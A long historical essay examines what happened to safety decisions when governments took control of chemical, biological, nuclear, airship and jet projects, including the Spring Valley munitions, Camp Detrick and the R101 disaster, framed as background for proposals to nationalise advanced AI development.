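# When the state takes over private and academic technology projects, and what happens to safety decisions

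## What a transfer to state control is, and how to judge its effect on safety

A transfer to state control happens when a government body gains the final say over a project that a firm, a university or an amateur society had led. Ownership may or may not change too. Chemical weapons, long-range rockets and nuclear reactors all went through such a transfer in at least one country during the twentieth century, usually when the work was close to producing something that could kill many people. In the best-known case, American uranium research moved from universities to an Army organisation, the Manhattan District, between 1939 and 1943. The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* sets out the steps. Some people now propose a similar transfer for the most capable artificial intelligence, which private companies build. The proposal raises the general question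 of whether handing a sufficiently dangerous private project to government makes it safer.

Handing a project to government can mean several different arrangements, and some of them give the state hardly any power over safety.

### The forms a transfer takes

The mildest form of state control is a research contract. The government pays and chooses the problem, and the work stays where it was. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that funded wartime research from 1941, awarded over 2,500 such contracts. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the standard clause, in which the contractor agreed to study a given problem and report by a fixed date, and OSRD stated the objective in general terms without prescribing a method. Contracts were short, six months for example, on the understanding that good work would earn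 an extension, so the state could stop a line of research by letting the contract lapse. Laboratories presumably still decided how to handle their materials from day to day.

The state can tighten its control over a project by changing the patent terms in a contract. Under OSRD's "long form", the contractor had the first right to patent an invention, and the government received a free licence for military use. Under the "short form", the government decided who would own the invention, and several companies had refused to sign on those terms. OSRD's fission contracts began on the long form. Gross and Sampat report that the agency moved them to the short form when it became clear that the research might lead to a bomb. The scientists and laboratories stayed the same, but the state now had the stronger claim to what they found.

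A secrecy order takes less from the inventor and can apply to people who have never dealt with the government. Under the US Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents may show an application to defence agencies even if the government has no property interest in the invention. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the Commissioner renews it for as long as the agency finds that the national interest requires it. In wartime, it lasts until a year after hostilities end. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but may forfeit the claim by publishing in spite of the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders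 in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier.

This gives the state control over who may learn of the invention, but no say over how the inventor builds or tests it. That is a problem for safety, because the inventor still manages the risk but outsiders can no longer criticize the work.

Compulsory purchase gives the state an owner's powers. Hansard (1943), the official report of the British Parliament, records that the Minister of Aircraft Production, Sir Stafford Cripps, acquired the shares of the aircraft maker Short Brothers under Defence Regulation 78. He told MPs on 14 April that he had acted because of an inquiry into the firm and had then replaced the directors (Hansard, 1943). The Treasury based the price on the middle market quotation of 17 March, which the Chancellor gave on 1 June as 29s. 3d. for an ordinary share (Hansard, 1943). Using the share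 numbers in Hansard (1952), that comes to roughly £1.47 million for the company.

Cripps also had a less drastic option. An MP who wanted Regulation 78 annulled reminded the House that ministers could already either take possession of an undertaking or control it (Hansard, 1941). Hansard records that Cripps chose control at another firm, General Aircraft Limited, where he appointed an "authorised controller".

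In a military takeover, the armed forces take possession of a plant but may well keep its existing managers. In one wartime order, President Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let the managers of the seized plants continue as far as the order's aims allowed. He also authorised the Secretary to protect the plants, the workers and their families.

A legal monopoly goes furthest because it closes the field to everyone else. The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and made it the sole owner of all fissionable material and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act revoked, with compensation, patents that were useful only for producing the material or for atomic weapons. It also restricted all data on weapons and production unless the AEC cleared them for publication. Firms could still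 run the AEC's plants, which was known as contractor operation, but they had to submit to frequent inspection and obey the AEC's safety and security rules. The AEC also had to recall material from any recipient who failed to observe its safety standards. An OSRD contract or a secrecy order gives the state no comparable explicit power over how people work.

The same people often go on doing the work after a transfer. A contractor keeps its staff, a seized plant may keep its managers, and a state monopoly can hire a private company to run its reactors. A transfer may therefore change the legal arrangements a great deal and the daily work very little, or the reverse, and the name of the legal instrument is a poor guide to which has happened.

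### Safety decisions, and four questions to ask about them

A safety decision is a choice to accept, reduce or refuse a risk of accident, exposure or catastrophe. Examples include deciding how long a worker may stay beside a leaking vessel, how far a reactor must be from a town, or whether a test can go ahead in unfavorable wind.

The decision to use a weapon is separate from decisions about its safety. People often confuse the two because the same governments make both and decisions about use are much better known. The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, distinguishes custody of nuclear weapons from authority to use them. Under President Truman, the AEC kept custody of almost the whole American stockpile. From President Eisenhower's time, the military held nearly all of it but still could not use a weapon without the President's authority, direct or delegated. Custody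 affects safety because whoever holds a bomb has to store and move it without accidents, but a state could do this scrupulously and still use the bomb in a terrible war.

Safety decisions are not always easy to separate from other decisions. The 1946 Act required the President to fix, at least once a year, how much fissionable material the AEC should produce. Such a quota is not in itself a safety decision. But the manager who has to meet it may find that some precautions take too much time, and whoever then drops them is accepting a risk, whether or not anyone records it.

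Four questions are worth asking about each historical case: who accepted the risk, who could object to the work or stop it, who had the information, and what happened to the organisation that began it.

The person who accepts a risk is often not the person exposed to it, so the answer to who accepts it should be a name or an office, not "the project". The power to object should also be distinguished from the power to stop something. The 1946 Act gave the armed services a Military Liaison Committee, which could take a complaint about the AEC to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, who could take it to the President. The same Act set up a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise on scientific and technical matters, but the clause that created it includes no such right of appeal. Both committees could object, but the services also had a way to get the AEC overruled.

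Information matters because people cannot object to a danger they have not heard of. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD let its divisions share only the information their work required. Under the general rule, called compartmentalisation, each worker learns only what the job requires. This protects secrets, but it can also mean that the engineer who designs a storage room does not know what will be stored there.

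What happens to the founding organisation affects safety because the people who started the work remember the near misses and know why a tiresome precaution exists. If they scatter, their successors may keep the precaution without knowing the reason for it, and someone in a hurry will drop it. If they stay together outside the state's chain of command, they can also act as informed critics. Founding organisations have fared very differently. The company that had been Short Brothers changed its name in 1947 to S.B. (Realisations) Ltd, while two laboratories that OSRD funded, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, still operate.

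### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing the number of accidents before and after a takeover does not isolate the takeover's effect on safety, because governments tend to take projects over in wartime, in a hurry, and just before the work grows much larger. Each of these conditions raises risk no matter who is in charge.

Write H(owner, conditions) for the harm a project does. What one wants to know is the effect of the owner with the conditions held fixed:

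H(state, large wartime project) − H(private, large wartime project)

What the record supplies is this:

H(state, large wartime project) − H(private, small peacetime project)

The two expressions differ by the extra harm that war and growth would have caused even under private control. Nobody observed that harm, because the private wartime project never existed. Subtracting one accident count from another attributes all of that harm to the government.

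In an invented example, 20 people at a university laboratory purify a toxic metal. They work 40,000 hours in a year and have two accidents. The army then takes over the project because of a war, and the following year 2,000 people in a new plant work 4 million hours and have 60 accidents. The number of accidents has risen thirtyfold, but the rate per 100,000 working hours has fallen from 5 to 1.5.

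That is too little evidence to call the army the safer operator, because the laboratory's rate is based on only two accidents. If accidents happen independently, a count of two is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average of about 0.2 to 7.2 a year, or 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 hours. The plant's rate of 1.5 is within that range, so the improvement could be luck. The worst possible accident may also be more serious at the plant. If the laboratory kept a kilogram of the metal and the plant keeps five tonnes, a fire at the plant could force a town to evacuate, whereas a laboratory fire would have closed only a corridor. The risk per hour worked, which matters more to employees, can therefore fall while the danger to neighbours rises.

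Some errors make state control look safer than it is. Whoever runs a project later benefits from what its founders learned from their mistakes. Governments also sometimes step in because a firm is doing badly, as Cripps did at Short Brothers after his inquiry, and a firm at its low point is likely to recover somewhat under almost any management. Secrecy is harder to correct for, because a state project that classifies its accident reports may appear to have a clean record only because the reports are hidden.

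Three other comparisons hold more of the conditions constant. The first is between different operators of the same plant. The site, machinery and hazard stay the same, although the later operator inherits worn equipment as well as experience. The second is between a state team and a private team that had the same task at the same time, as with two British airships in the 1920s. Such cases are rare, and with only one project on each side, chance plays a large part in the result. The third is between countries that use the same technology. The physics of a reactor is the same everywhere while the institutions around it differ, but so do wealth, the pressure of events and the value that rulers place on a worker's life. None of these comparisons is an experiment, but if they lead to the same conclusion, together they are better evidence than any single accident count.

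### Nuclear terms and units of dose

Much of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, where the jump in scale resulted from the physics as well as the war. This account draws on Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), with some additions from standard textbooks.

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons. Atoms of one element all have the same number of protons but may differ in neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split into two smaller ones, a process called fission. Fission releases a large amount of energy and more neutrons, usually two. If these neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction.

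Whether the reaction lasts depends on how many of those neutrons cause another fission before they escape or something else absorbs them. At criticality, each fission leads on average to exactly one more, and the reaction just sustains itself. The margin is narrow, because small differences in that average compound. If 1,000 fissions lead to an average of 0.99 more each, there are about 370 after a hundred generations, while an average of 1.01 gives about 2,700. A generation can take a small fraction of a second.

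The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, and it varies with purity, shape and surroundings. A solution that is harmless in a tall, thin vessel can start a sustained chain reaction when someone pours it into a wide one, exposing people nearby to a burst of radiation. Early estimates were very imprecise. In 1941 a British committee put the critical mass of uranium-235 at ten kilograms, and an American committee put it between two and a hundred.

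A reactor keeps a chain reaction going at a controlled rate. The first ones were stacks of graphite blocks and uranium, which is why they were called "piles" during the war. The graphite is a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat.

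Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in steps, into plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg showed in 1941 that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235, which made it a second possible bomb material. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium, but they must work behind heavy shielding because the used fuel is highly radioactive.

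The other route is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two uranium isotopes are chemically identical, so they can only be separated by their small difference in weight. One method pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier repeatedly, because the lighter molecules pass slightly more readily. Another bends a stream of charged atoms in a magnetic field. According to Gosling, a single magnetic instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. Anyone who wanted kilograms within a few years, whether a private owner or an army, had to build an industry.

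Radiation doses come in several units, and old records mix them. The roentgen, which wartime doctors used, measures how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionise air. The rad measures the energy the body absorbs, and the rem adjusts it for the type of radiation, since some types do more damage for the same energy. The modern equivalents are the gray (100 rads) and the sievert (100 rems). For gamma rays over the whole body, one roentgen, one rad and one rem are close enough to treat as equal. Natural sources give most people a few tenths of a rem a year, and about 400 rems in a short time would kill half of those exposed if they were untreated. In wartime documents, the "tolerance dose" is the daily exposure that doctors then treated as harmless.

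Workers can also receive a radiation dose from material inside their bodies. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which a sheet of paper will stop, so a speck on a bench does little harm from a distance. But plutonium in the lungs or bones irradiates the surrounding tissue for years, and the worker's film badge does not detect this radiation.

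## Chemical and biological weapons research in the United States, 1917–1969

The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service took over two weapons programmes from civilian control during the world wars. President Wilson moved poison gas research to the Army in June 1918, against the wishes of the man who ran it. Biological weapons research followed in June 1944, after its civilian director suggested that the Army take on more of it.

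### Gas research moves from the Bureau of Mines to the Army

The Bureau of Mines was a civilian agency in the Interior Department, and much of its work concerned miners' safety. About 2,000 people a year died in mines between 1900 and 1910, many of them from gas, according to Distillations' *Chemical Warfare* (2015). In his *Report to the Secretary of the Interior* (1918), the Bureau's director, Van H. Manning, described about ten years of work on poisonous gases, masks, rescue apparatus and the treatment of gassed men. In February 1917, with war against Germany likely, one of his engineers suggested applying this experience to war gases, and Manning offered the Bureau's help to the military the next day.

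The official Army history, *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Brophy, Miles and Cochrane, 1959), describes how the research was organised. The National Research Council, which organised scientists for government work, made Manning chairman of a subcommittee on noxious gases in April. By the end of May he had the help of 118 chemists in 21 universities, three companies and three government agencies. They could start at once in their own laboratories, whereas a new government laboratory would have taken months to equip. The Bureau later set up a central station at American University, then on the edge of Washington. The first chemists found no heating when they arrived in September 1917, and set up their apparatus on improvised benches while plumbers and electricians worked around them.

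The military gained a good deal of control over this work before any formal transfer. The Bureau itself paid for the research only until the end of June 1917. By March 1918, according to Manning's figures, the Army and Navy had provided $1,112,000. The Army had also taken over parts of the organisation, first the people who supervised gas mask production and then, in December 1917, a group of chemical engineers. So by then the Bureau was doing something close to contract research for the armed services.

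The purpose of the research changed early too. The first task was to protect soldiers with masks, but by July 1917 the staff were also studying gases for use against the enemy. A civilian agency concerned with miners' safety had begun to develop weapons a year before the Army took over the research, so the transfer did not cause the move from protective research to weapons research.

The formal transfer began with Major General William Sibert, whom the War Department put in charge of its Gas Service in May 1918. Several Army branches and the Bureau were sharing the work, and Sibert wanted all of it in one organisation. He persuaded the Secretary of War, Newton Baker, who then had to persuade President Wilson. Brophy and colleagues report that Manning and his associates opposed the move "vigorously". According to Distillations, they argued that civilian chemists worked best under civilian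 control. Wilson hesitated, then ordered the transfer on 25 June 1918 under the Overman Act, a wartime law that let him rearrange government agencies.

Wilson and Baker gave their reasons in two letters reprinted in the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *U. S. Army Gas Service* (1918). Wilson told Manning that putting the work under a single direction would be more efficient, and that he had hesitated only because the Bureau had done it so well. Baker wrote that gas warfare had become more pressing and that whoever directed it needed the widest possible control. He promised to keep Manning's group of scientists together. Neither man mentioned accidents, the health of the staff or the people who lived near the station. Manning's argument, as far as it survives, was also about how to get good work out of chemists. Both sides were arguing about efficiency,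 and no one in these exchanges discussed safety, although responsibility for it was being transferred too.

The daily work changed little. The War Department made George Burrell, who had led the research for Manning, a colonel and gave the other leaders equivalent ranks, and the scientists kept the same assignments. Distillations puts the number transferred at 1,700 chemists, which seems too high because Brophy and colleagues count 1,682 people in total on the day of the transfer, including 1,034 technicians. The staff had more than tripled in the previous six months, so the rapid growth that makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable took place mostly under the Bureau.

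Military rank did matter for safety, because an Army officer in wartime could not leave if he thought the work too dangerous, as a professor on loan from a university presumably could.

After the armistice the Bureau tried to get its station back. In January 1919 it asked Congress for $200,000 to turn the site into a peacetime laboratory (U.S. House of Representatives, *American University Experiment Station, Bureau of Mines*, 1919), where it planned, among other things, to develop masks for sailors and factory workers. The Overman Act would have returned the buildings within six months of the end of the war, and the order that created the Chemical Warfare Service gave the Service a similar time limit. But in 1919 the Service's general and his former officers began a publicity campaign to save it. The Service survived, moved its remaining research to Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, and became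 the Chemical Corps in 1946. The wartime transfer, though meant to be temporary, had led to a permanent military organisation with its own interest in continuing the work.

### Safety at the gas station, and the shells under Spring Valley

Both the Bureau and the Army took some steps to protect workers. Manning's staff list for March 1918 includes a man in charge of "Industrial Poisoning Prevention", and his physiologists supervised laboratories and factories to keep employees from being poisoned. At the University of Wisconsin, a group had been studying how to protect gas factory workers since September 1917. For the Army, Captain Edwin Chance designed the first plant for filling gas shells at Edgewood. He rejected the French methods partly because they injured too many workers. According to Brophy and colleagues, he divided the plant into four self-contained buildings and kept their exhaust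 outlets more than 400 feet apart to prevent dangerous concentrations of gas.

The Bureau and the Army both had flaws in their safety records. The Bureau tested many of its masks on men. It also organised the hurried production of 25,000 masks for the first American troops in France, but these didn't keep out a gas that was coming into wide use, so the soldiers wore British and French masks instead. The Army first tried to interest private companies in making gas, but most declined, partly because the work was so dangerous. It then made the gas at Edgewood with officers and enlisted men, who could not refuse the work and numbered more than 7,000 at the peak.

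People outside the fence had less protection. The planners at American University knew that field tests could endanger the neighbourhood, and the Bureau built underground concrete pits for testing bombs. But some of the wooden test buildings were deliberately flimsy, so that an accidental explosion would blow out the walls and give the people inside a better chance of surviving. This was a sensible precaution for the staff, but the escaping gas could reach neighbours who had not agreed to the risk.

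On 3 August 1918, less than six weeks after the transfer, apparatus exploded in a small manufacturing building and a cloud of gas drifted to the house of Nathan Scott, a former senator. Scott and his sister needed medical treatment. His wife was unharmed and told reporters that they had been "slightly gassed". Almost three months later, the commissioners who governed Washington asked Baker to move the tests elsewhere. Baker replied that the station did only research and that most production took place at other sites, which barely addressed their request, since the gas had come from the station.

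It is hard to judge from one accident whether the Army ran the site less carefully than the Bureau had, and there may have been others. Few complaints from neighbours survive, but newspapers and officials would listen to Scott. The girls at a nearby reform school, most of them Black, farmed land close to the station. The school's reports mention no harm from the military camps, but a girl with sore eyes would have had much more trouble than Scott getting the Secretary of War's attention.

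The most effective objection came from inside the Army. The Chemical Warfare Service wanted to keep the station permanently and discussed buying the whole university, which the trustees offered for $2 million. The Army's chief of engineers, Major General William Black, argued in October 1918 that gas research could endanger the growing number of residents and would lower the value of their property. The Army's appraisers also thought the price too high, and then the war ended. The Service had to look for a more isolated site, and work at the university stopped on 31 December. Black's argument favored safety, but it is impossible to know whether it would have prevailed in the middle of the war.

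Closing the station created a much longer-lasting hazard. The government had promised the landowners to restore the ground, so the Army filled in trenches and pits, some of which still held the remains of tests. According to the U.S. Army's *Complex, extensive remediation wins Army award*, people at the station had also buried chemicals and equipment in disposal trenches, as was usual at the time. The research was secret, the staff scattered, and people forgot where the pits were. Builders later put houses on the land, in a district called Spring Valley.

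On 5 January 1993, workmen laying a sewer pipe there dug up old munitions. For four weeks, nearby residents had to leave the neighbourhood during working hours. The first search recovered 141 items, 97 of them high explosives and 44 suspected of containing chemicals. The official clean-up area came to cover about 660 acres, with some 1,600 private properties and several embassies, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Spring Valley*.

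The clean-up has been slow. The Army Corps of Engineers closed a university sports field for arsenic testing in 2001. The Eagle's *What we know about the ongoing cleanup projects on AU property* (2017) reported that workers digging at 4825 Glenbrook Road in August 2017 showed signs of exposure to a chemical that the Army's air monitors had missed. The Corps stopped work there to investigate, and held a closing ceremony for the property on 23 November 2021 (Mitchell, *Army Corps marks completion of remediation, restoration efforts*, 2021). Crews had meanwhile noticed wartime debris in a hillside on the campus, and the Corps began to dig there in January 2024. The clean-up therefore continued well past 2020, the completion date in the Defense Department data that ProPublica's *Spring Valley* reproduces.

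According to the same data, the cost was $260 million, with another $16.1 million expected. Even allowing for inflation, that is more than ten times what the armed services had provided for the gas research up to March 1918. I would not attribute the whole cost to Army control, since some of the waste came from the Bureau's tests and civilian laboratories also buried waste. The damage came from burying the waste in secret and then breaking up the organisation whose staff knew where it was.

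### Biological weapons and the War Research Service

Biological weapons research had a civilian agency from the start, though the War Department was closely involved. In October 1941 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to study the danger of biological warfare. Its committee, under the bacteriologist Edwin Fred of the University of Wisconsin, reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was feasible and that the country should prepare defensive and offensive measures. This account comes from *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, a secret report to the Secretary of War by George Merck, who then ran the programme.

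Stimson wrote to President Roosevelt that April to recommend a civilian agency. Some of the scientists thought the work belonged in the War Department, but the Army's General Staff preferred civilians. Stimson argued that the subject was mostly a matter of public health and agriculture, and that a civilian agency would help keep the public from worrying that the Army meant to use such weapons offensively. He added that the work would inevitably produce offensive knowledge, and he did not rule out reprisals.

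Roosevelt approved, and the War Research Service began work in 1942 inside the Federal Security Agency, a civilian welfare and health department. Merck, who headed the drug company of the same name, became its director. He kept the organisation small and placed research in existing university and government laboratories. The service had no official connection with the armed forces, but Merck writes that it worked under Stimson's informal direction, consulted his office on every policy, and relied on the armed services to issue orders.

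The Army's role grew as the work moved beyond laboratory research. In November 1942 the War Research Service asked the Chemical Warfare Service to take on large-scale development, and construction of a secure research centre began in April 1943 at Camp Detrick, a former airfield in Frederick, Maryland. Projects that had begun in universities moved there as they matured. In December 1943 American intelligence received inconclusive reports that Germany might be planning a biological attack, and the War Research Service suggested in response that the War Department take more responsibility. Roosevelt gave the department full responsibility in June 1944.

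Manning had opposed the transfer of his program and Merck had helped arrange the transfer of his own, but neither had the final say afterward. Merck could at least still object, as Stimson's special consultant and the chairman of a committee that advised him on policy. A new panel of Academy scientists replaced the old one, but neither Merck nor these advisers could stop the work. Stimson had already forbidden stockpiling lethal material without his consent, and an October 1944 order required War Department approval before anyone produced an agent in quantity.

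Excluding the public from all of this was civilian policy before it was Army policy. Merck's staff watched the press for leaks and signs of panic about epidemics, and tried to discourage public speculation about biological warfare. Merck considered it a success that people were not alarmed.

### Protecting the workers at Camp Detrick

The Army built a serious safety programme at Camp Detrick. Arnold Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, directed it for most of the time until President Nixon ended the offensive biological programme in 1969. The safety programme's basic idea was to put a barrier between the worker and the microbe rather than rely on the worker being careful.

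Workers did the most dangerous tasks in sealed cabinets, reaching in through long gloves attached to the cabinet wall. Fans kept the air pressure inside lower than in the room, so that a small leak would draw air in rather than let microbes out, and filters cleaned the air before it left. Air in the laboratories likewise flowed from clean areas towards contaminated ones and out through filters. Staff also received vaccines where these existed.

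Wedum's group kept records of infections and investigated their causes. Often no one could remember an accident, so his staff studied ordinary laboratory tasks and found that many released invisible droplets into the air. Without the records, people could easily have blamed such infections on bad luck or carelessness. From the 1950s, Detrick's safety staff also held meetings with people from other laboratories, which eventually grew into a civilian professional association for biological safety.

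Army physicians later counted 456 work-related infections and three deaths at Detrick during the offensive programme. A microbiologist died of anthrax in 1951, as did an electrician in 1958, and an animal caretaker died of a viral infection in 1964. The reported rate was below ten infections per million hours worked, or at most about one a year for every fifty full-time workers. The Army thought this compared well with other laboratories, but the count was its own, and if the hours include those of clerks and guards, the risk to laboratory staff was higher than this average.

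### The release over San Francisco

In September 1950 the military secretly released bacteria from a Navy ship off San Francisco to find out how vulnerable a coastal city was to biological attack. The Army believed the bacteria were harmless. Neither the residents nor the doctors at Stanford University's hospital, which was then in the city, knew about the test.

In the following months, those doctors found eleven patients infected with *Serratia marcescens*, one of the species released, which they had rarely seen cause disease. Edward Nevin, a retired pipe fitter recovering from prostate surgery, died on 1 November after the infection reached his heart. The doctors published the cases in 1951 as a medical curiosity. Newspapers revealed the test in 1976, and the next year the Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969.

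The evidence for a link is the timing of the infections and their rarity at that hospital. But the patients had all recently had medical procedures, a common way for this species to enter the body, and other hospitals in the city reported no similar outbreak. Government scientists later examined samples from many other *Serratia* outbreaks and did not find the test strain. That suggests the strain seldom causes disease, but it does not show what infected these eleven people. The test may have killed Nevin, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it did.

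Nevin's family sued the government and lost in 1981. The trial judge found that they had not proved the cause of death. He also held that the government was immune, because the law allowing lawsuits against it exempts official policy decisions. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 1983.

Casualty numbers cannot show whether the Army protected its workers better than the public, because the two groups faced very different risks. Detrick had 456 infections and three deaths, compared with eleven infections and one death in San Francisco, even if the test caused them all. But the workers handled dangerous microbes for years, while the residents were briefly exposed to one that the Army thought safe.

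A Detrick worker with a fever could see a doctor who knew what he had been handling, and his illness might lead to a new precaution. Nevin's doctors did not know about the test, and 26 years passed before anyone outside the government could ask whether it had harmed him. The Army did seek consent for some research, recruiting about 2,300 soldiers from 1954, mostly Seventh-day Adventists, as volunteers for medical studies connected with Detrick. It did not ask San Francisco's residents for consent, just as the operators of nuclear plants did not ask the people who lived downwind of their secret releases.

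Military control is only part of the explanation. Merck's civilian agency had also withheld information from the public, and any employer has reason to protect trained staff whose illnesses interrupt the work. But a private company that had released the same bacteria over San Francisco could not have claimed the government's immunity for policy decisions, although Nevin's family would still have had to prove what caused his death.

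## Airships, rockets and the jet engine in Britain and Germany, 1922–1948

In the 1920s, the British Air Ministry and a subsidiary of the arms firm Vickers each built an airship to the same specification, so a state builder can be compared with a private one. Starting in 1932, the German Army took over rocket work that amateurs in Berlin had begun. In 1944, the British government bought the small company in which Frank Whittle had developed the jet engine.

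### The Burney scheme becomes two airships

A rigid airship has a metal frame with a fabric cover, and bags of hydrogen inside the frame lift it. In the early 1920s an aeroplane could fly only a few hundred miles without landing, and journeys to India or Australia took weeks by sea. In 1922 Sir Dennistoun Burney, a former naval officer, proposed that Vickers build six airships for a commercial service to the Empire.

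The government spent two years considering this, partly because two departments wanted control of airships. Davison's *The R.101 story* (2015) includes an account of a meeting in April 1924 written by Sir Geoffrey Salmond, who was in charge of research at the Air Ministry. The Admiralty would accept only a scheme that put Burney in charge of construction and produced a single ship. Salmond believed that the Admiralty really wanted to take airships away from the Air Ministry, and he wrote that his ministry's prestige was now at stake.

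The government decided on two airships. Burney's new Vickers subsidiary, the Airship Guarantee Company, would build R100 in Yorkshire for a fixed price and to a fairly conventional design. The Air Ministry's own Royal Airship Works at Cardington, near Bedford, would build R101 and try out as many new ideas as it could. Each ship was to carry up to 100 passengers and reach India with one stop in Egypt. The ministry paid for both, so R100 was private only in that a company designed and built it under contract.

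Safety had some influence on the specification. In 1921 an earlier airship, R38, broke up over the River Humber, killing its designer and most of its crew. The inquiry led to much stricter rules on strength. The specification also ruled out petrol engines for flights to the tropics because petrol vapour catches fire easily.

At the design stage, the state team at Cardington was in some ways more careful than Burney's company. Before starting on R101, it built a full-size section of the frame, hung it from a shed door and measured the strain under load. It also fitted diesel engines, whose fuel was much harder to ignite, although they weighed over 17 tons and R100's engines weighed under 9. Burney's company used petrol in R100 after its alternative ran late, and the ministry sent the ship to Canada instead of India.

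### R101's safety decisions, 1929–1930

R101 was too heavy when it first flew in October 1929. Its structure weighed 110 tons instead of the specified 90, and its gas lifted 3.4 tons less than planned. The new strength rules, the diesel engines, and the cabins, lounge and dining room for 100 people were all partly responsible. Designing the ship to be strong and fireproof had helped leave it with too little lift to reach India, so its builders had to find more.

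On 18 November Wing Commander Reginald Colmore, who ran the Royal Airship Works, proposed three remedies: removing fittings, enlarging the gasbags by letting out the wires that held them, and cutting the ship in half to insert another bay with its own gasbag. Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, approved ten days later. He agreed that a flight to India early in 1930 might do harm and asked for every effort to make one at the end of September.

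Thomson also wanted to take 100 Members of Parliament up in R101 before it had finished its trials. The ship's first officer, Noel Atherstone, wrote in his diary that the crew removed the emergency rations and parachutes to free enough lift for the guests.

Letting out the wires gained about three tons of lift but undid one of the best features of the design. Michael Rope, the engineer responsible for the wiring, had designed it so the bags never touched the frame. Nobody had needed to smooth the metal around them, so the threaded ends of bolts faced inwards, and the enlarged bags now rubbed against them. On 1 July 1930 the ship's designer, Vincent Richmond, recorded that his staff had found a very large number of holes in the bags.

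The fabric cover was also rotting. In June Richmond and Colmore received a note on the covers of both airships, which concluded that there was "no margin of safety for flight in rough atmosphere". According to Davison, nobody passed the note on to the ministry. Atherstone examined a piece of R101's cover on 2 July and found that he could tear it like paper. Cardington replaced most of the cover that summer but left some of the original fabric near the nose.

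On 3 July Frank McWade, the resident inspector from the ministry's Aeronautical Inspection Department, reported that the gasbags were rubbing against the frame at thousands of points. Staff had wrapped the projections in fabric, but he thought the padding would work loose in flight and might hide corrosion. He refused to recommend an extension of the ship's permit to fly, or any further certificate, until someone fixed the problem properly, which he knew might mean taking out all the gasbags.

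Colmore, whose own organisation had built the ship, replied on 8 July that padding was an acceptable way to prevent holes. He and his superior at the ministry, Sir John Higgins, overruled McWade. Six days later Thomson, who had made his plans around the schedule, told Higgins, "I must insist on the programme for the Indian flight being adhered to".

The new bay lengthened the ship to 777 feet. According to *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931), a summary of the inquiry's findings, it added a net 8.6 tons of useful lift, bringing the total to 49.3 tons, but Thomson had asked for 55. Dr Jones, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, had worried in January that the extra bay would make the ship less stable. After the crash, he and a colleague tested a new model for the inquiry and wrote that the bay alone would have justified further experiments before the flight.

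The only trial of the lengthened ship took place on 1 October, three days before it left for India. Cardington had planned a 24-hour flight but ended it after 16 hours, allegedly so that Higgins's successor, Hugh Dowding, could attend a meeting. An oil cooler failed, so the crew could not run all five engines at full speed, which R101 had never done. Dowding later told the inquiry that he had instructed Colmore to run the full-speed test soon after leaving for India. Colmore's widow said her husband had understood this as a suggestion, but either way they planned to finish testing the ship with the Secretary of State on board.

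R101 still needed a certificate of airworthiness, for which the ministry relied on two outside professors, Leonard Bairstow and Alfred Pippard. They visited Cardington on 18 September. Richmond satisfied them on everything except what would happen if the ship pitched nose-down with a gasbag deflated. He answered on 24 September that the pilot would have time to correct it. He thought only a sudden vertical air current could put the ship in that position, and admitted that nobody had a reliable way to estimate the load from one. The ministry issued the certificate in the last days before departure.

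The ship left Cardington on the evening of 4 October in worsening weather. Shortly after two in the morning it dived near Beauvais in northern France, recovered briefly, dived again and hit the ground at little more than 10 miles an hour. The hydrogen then caught fire. Of the 54 people on board, 48 died, including Thomson, Colmore, Richmond, Rope and Atherstone.

### One ministry as client, builder and inspector

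Sir John Simon, a lawyer and politician, led the public inquiry with two assessors and heard 42 witnesses in its first ten days. His *Report of the R.101 inquiry* appeared in March 1931. Davison quotes its main conclusion, that one or more of the forward gasbags lost a large amount of gas, probably after something like a tear in the front of the cover. The extract in The National Archives' *R101 airship disaster* suggests that this happened suddenly, because the crew had changed watch as usual at two o'clock and the captain would not have let tired men go to bed if he had known of serious trouble.

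McWade, the ship's inspector, may not have identified the fault that brought it down. The padding seems to have worked fairly well on the October trial, since the crew had to release gas before landing. The Evening Post (1930) reported that McWade told the inquiry the padding was satisfactory before the ship left, although the bags still pressed on the frame. But when Simon asked whether he would have granted the ship a certificate to fly, McWade said he would not.

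In his private notes, J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, one of Simon's assessors, blamed the organisation. He wrote that nobody in the Air Ministry had the power to veto a project that the Secretary of State wanted and the engineers had not finished. He thought the ministry's governing council needed someone strong and independent enough to veto such a project.

His diagnosis fits the sequence of decisions. The ministry was a customer for R100, so it could insist on the trials in the contract, and the company would have to pay for any delay or repair. If it had insisted on the same for R101, the ministry would have had to spend its own money, miss its deadline and damage its reputation with a public that had been hearing about the India flight for years. McWade worked for the ministry, as did the men who overruled him. Bairstow and Pippard did not, but they depended on Richmond for much of what they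 knew.

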